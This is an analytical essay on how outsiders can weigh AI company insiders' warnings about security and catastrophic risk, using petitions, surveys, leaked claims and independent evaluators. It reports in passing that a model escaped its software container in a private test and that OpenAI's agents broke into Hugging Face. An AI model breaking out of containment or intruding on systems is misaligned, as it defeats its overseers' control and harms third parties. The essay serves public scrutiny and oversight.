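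*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *View* called its methods for preventing cheating "pretty far-out" and compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. On a smaller scale, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two countries deal with an accident before either mistakes it for an attack, but it can't show whether either is secretly training a model.

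### Work that needs no agreement

A company can do a great deal of safety and security work on its own. Altman called for shared standards in August, but OpenAI paused its training without waiting for them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). After the lawsuit over a joint slowdown, he also said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. OpenAI limited its staff's standing access to sensitive systems and removed shared services that an intruder might exploit, steps that required no competitor's consent and would raise no antitrust objection.

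Many of these measures make sense even for a company that cares only about its own losses. Using invented numbers again, suppose that fixing a faulty access rule costs 1 and reduces the chance of theft from 40 to 30 per cent. The company expects to save 2, so it should fix the rule whatever its rivals do.

Competition is therefore a poor excuse for the months in which, according to the former researcher, OpenAI left its staff able to take model weights undetected. Fixing the flaw might have taken engineers off other projects for a few days, but OpenAI would hardly have lost its lead. More likely, nobody with enough authority treated the fix as urgent.

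A careful company can sometimes push its rivals to adopt its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Amodei is describing his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible because the companies compete hard for researchers. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits may praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that Anthropic, by staying at the frontier, encourages its rivals to race for capabilities.

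Competition for staff can lead companies to copy a practice that costs little, such as giving outside evaluators a desk. It is less likely to persuade a rival to isolate its best models from the internet or stop training for six months, because the lost sales would far outweigh any gain in recruits. Companies can reasonably argue that measures this expensive require a common rule.

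## How far can outsiders rely on what insiders say?

An employee of an AI company can reliably report that an access rule is faulty but may know little about what Chinese spies have done with it. Outsiders therefore have to ask how the employee could know each thing they claim. Jacob Coxon's resignation is a good example, because he made four claims that need different kinds of support.

| Coxon's claim | Type of evidence | What would support it |
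|---|---|---|
| Executives tone down for the press what they fear in private | First-hand observation, if he heard them himself | Other people who were present, or internal messages |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Second-hand report | Those people saying so themselves |
| It could do so by the end of the decade | Forecast | A convincing account of how, and a good record of earlier forecasts |
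| OpenAI and Anthropic are not acting responsibly | Value judgment | Agreement about how much risk a company may take |

When Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon, they confirmed that some senior safety researchers hold this belief, but not that it is true. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent. These odds are personal estimates of something that has never happened, not measurements.

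Staff deserve much more trust when they report an unfixed fault. The former OpenAI researcher who told Gladstone about two security flaws said that testers had recorded one of them in the company's internal documents. An investigator with access to those documents could check in an afternoon whether the record exists.

### What staff can't see from their desks

The record wouldn't show whether anyone had used the flaw. Showing that would take traces on the network, intercepted messages or a defector, and most AI researchers never see such evidence. Harris and Harris reasoned that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too, which is plausible but only an inference.

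AI researchers also have no special expertise in how China would respond to an American slowdown. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) includes an interview with a professor from China who said Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money. The professor can't speak for the Chinese government, but probably knew more about the subject than most engineers in San Francisco.

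For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government. Seventy-two per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The survey closed on July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the respondents were not reacting to that news.

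These practitioners' answers show that people outside the companies also worry about control. But more than 93 per cent of the practitioners had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, supported the survey. The Pentagon, however, rejected the extinction warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

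### What the signature rates show

On the evening of July 28, 2026, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

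These rates are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count the same entry twice. Google DeepMind's rate is the least reliable. *Pacing the Frontier* lists signatories from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but the staff number appears to cover only DeepMind. If so, DeepMind's true rate that evening was below 1.9 per cent. All three rates are from the first day, and the total number of signatories later reached roughly 1,400, according to The Next Web.

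Trask's figures show that the statement had support well beyond a few dissidents, especially at Anthropic, where about one employee in ten signed on the first day. But they can't show how many employees agreed with it. Suppose 60 per cent of a company's staff agree with a statement, half of those hear about it in time, and a third of those are willing to sign. Then about 10 per cent of the staff will sign. Almost the same share will sign if only 12 per cent agree, but 90 per cent of those hear about it in time and 90 per cent of those who hear are willing to sign.

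A missing signature is not evidence of disagreement, because an engineer may have been on holiday, may have a visa that depends on the job, or may think the statement is too weak. Differences between companies in how many employees signed are also hard to interpret, because signing took less courage where the chief executive had signed too.

Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known researchers signed. This makes it harder to dismiss the signatories as junior or badly informed. But the list also includes recruiters and sales staff, who may know little more than outsiders do about how the models behave.

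### What surveys add

No public survey appears to have sampled staff at frontier AI companies at random. The interviews by Field and colleagues come closest, with 11 current or former employees of these companies among the 25 participants. Two larger surveys covered AI researchers in general. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, ran one in 2023 and defends its methods in its *FAQ*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds estimates from AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

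| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, a 15% response | Median 5% chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers, 77% of them at universities or research organisations | 3% worried most about existential risk |
| Field and colleagues | August to September 2025 | 25 of 182 researchers invited | 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |
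| Forecasting Research Institute | May to June 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | Median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62% |

The 5 per cent and the 3 per cent don't contradict each other, because AI Impacts asked for a probability, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about criminals using AI, the most common type of answer. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the answers in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face incident.

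Both large surveys may have missed people with different views. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started their survey out of 99,516 invited. They analysed only 4,260 responses, which is why AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 per cent. About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited to its own survey didn't answer. Mitchell, who was one of them, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. Another researcher, Dietterich, doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully.

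Survey answers can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Knowledge may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

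Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is high by comparison, although Fortune called it close to the 10 per cent that the typical researcher gave in 2022 when asked about losing control of AI. The main question in the 2023 survey set no deadline, so a researcher who answered 5 per cent was allowing for much more time than Hubinger.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were also less pessimistic. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. Hubinger thought a worse outcome was at least twice as likely, and in less time. He knows Anthropic's unreleased models better than most of the panel, but the forecast also depends on future inventions and government responses, which he can't see from inside Anthropic.

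### Gladstone's witnesses

Harris and Harris say they spent four years working closely with a network of insiders at AI companies and national security agencies. That probably helped nervous employees trust them, but it also made their sources less typical, because an engineer who thinks security is adequate has little reason to seek out investigators. Some sources had goals of their own. One researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a company tour and urged the brothers to recommend nationalising frontier AI research.

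The brothers were also arguing for policy recommendations, and evidence of weak security strengthens their case. That doesn't make the evidence false, and they printed some objections. In one footnote, a former OpenAI researcher disputes their claim that executives underestimate espionage. They also warn that excessive security could slow American research and let China get ahead.

The redactions are a bigger problem. Harris and Harris had good reason to hide how a cheap attack could disable a data centre. But they redacted several lines right after their account of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal, and they randomised the length of every redaction. Readers therefore can't tell how much text is missing, or whether it cites a document, quotes another witness or only gives the brothers' opinion.

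Some of what the brothers' sources said has held up well. In February 2025, insiders said that AI had written up to half of their company's code, and they expected the share to reach 75 per cent by the end of the year. Anthropic's share was above 80 per cent by May 2026. The insiders may have worked at another company, but they were right about the trend. The brothers also reported a private test in which a model got much further than researchers had expected in escaping its software container. That report is easier to believe now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

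This record is a reason to take Gladstone's sources seriously when they describe their own work. It gives much less support to the claim that foreign states regularly steal model weights, which no company has confirmed.

### Anonymous sources in the press

A reporter who protects a source usually knows the person's name and job, and may have seen documents. Readers have to trust the reporter's judgment, but they can look at how many sources support a claim, whether those sources saw the events themselves and whether the company denied it. The Axios report on unreleased models does fairly well, with more than two dozen sources and company replies that didn't dispute the central claim. The first report of Aschenbrenner's dismissal relied on one unnamed source, but OpenAI later confirmed the dismissal.

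Repeating such evidence does not strengthen it. Several outlets summarised the Axios report within days, so a reader could easily have seen five headlines based on one set of interviews. Honest sources have reason to stay anonymous, since companies do fire people for sharing information. But anonymity also makes exaggeration less risky, because a source whose story turns out to be wrong will not lose their reputation.

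### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. Warnings can encourage regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a training delay, so caution doesn't always hurt a company financially.

Financial self-interest poorly explains the fears of employees who gave up or risked money by speaking. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. Harris and Harris also compared the views of 12 current and former researchers on loss of control, and saw no noticeable difference between those with and without a financial interest in AI companies. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the comparison does not support the idea that money explains the fear.

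The objection that insiders' warnings are marketing is weakest when the warning is about poor security. A rumour that a model is frighteningly capable might help sales, but a report that any employee could copy its weights would not. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that its defences were too weak, which supported what insiders had been saying since 2024. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident advertised its models' hacking skills, but it also revealed that staff had let the test continue after an alarm, which a marketing department would probably have left out.

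A company's warnings deserve more suspicion than its employees' warnings, particularly when the company asks for rules that would burden its competitors. Outsiders can still use the company's warnings by separating the facts it admits from the policy it recommends.

### Sincere people can be wrong together

Employees may be sincere and still mistaken, because AI companies attract people who already expect AI to transform the world. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for these companies. Those who had worked at the companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of AI that improves itself. Researchers who have debated a forecast with one another for years have not reached their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have.

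Academics face pressures too. One participant said an academic who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said academics feared losing funding. Academics were more likely than company researchers to expect major obstacles to automating AI research, but these pressures may partly explain their doubts.

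People outside the companies are also concerned. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brings together scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. According to The Next Web, Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of extinction seemed a not unreasonable estimate. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, so he no longer has an employer's product to promote.

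The size of the public reaction to a warning is poor evidence of whether the warning is true. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Coxon's post spread far more widely than Jan Leike's very similar 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which had 6.1 million views. By September 2026 many Americans were already angry about data centres. Lichtenberg also points to "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, though these can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

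### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept everything employees have seen and still reject their conclusions. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that the incidents of summer 2026 involved one narrow kind of AI agent. Companies gave these agents hacking tools, removed the models' guardrails, placed few limits on what they could do and let them run for days without supervision. Newport notes that OpenAI checked tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. If ordinary coding agents are the right comparison, the companies have an engineering problem they could solve by no longer building the narrow kind, which Newport thinks would cost them almost no revenue.

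Insiders have also made bad forecasts. Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Someone who has watched models improve quickly may overestimate how long that pace will last. Newport thinks that current AI agents cannot become superintelligent by themselves, and that the companies pursue the riskiest agents because many of their leaders and staff share a quasi-religious hope of creating a superintelligence.

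This is a good argument against treating a figure like 10 per cent as established, but a less convincing reason to relax. AI companies want agents that can carry out long research projects with little help, so the risky kind may not stay rare. Newport agrees that such agents can do great harm without being superintelligent, and calls for action against the companies. The argument also doesn't address the concerns about theft, because a foreign state could misuse a stolen model even if the model never acted on its own.

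### How outsiders could check

Outsiders would depend less on individual employees if independent experts could look inside the companies. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted, but readers of Gladstone's report have no comparable assurance.

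Two companies have since let assessors stay longer. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand what happens inside them. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

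Both arrangements are an improvement, since an assessor who works in the building can ask an engineer to show the logs. Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners stationed inside a bank, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while AI assessors are there because the company agreed to have them. Companies can also redact the most important evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's earlier public findings about the company's speed of progress, so assessors should say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Many assessors come from the same small field as the staff they examine, so some should come from outside it.

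CAISI's government testing evaluates what models can do, but a model's score on a hacking test doesn't show who can copy its weights. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues broadly agreed that the government lacks dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Harris and Harris want the NSA and private specialists to test the companies' defences by attacking them.

Such a test could settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's unfixed flaws. A cleared tester could put a worthless file the same size as the model weights where the company stores them, then try to copy it out from an ordinary employee's account. The tester could publish whether anyone noticed and how long the company took to fix the problem, without explaining the method. The government would have to rely on its intelligence agencies to find out whether a foreign state already has the real weights, and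 those agencies could brief Congress in a classified session.
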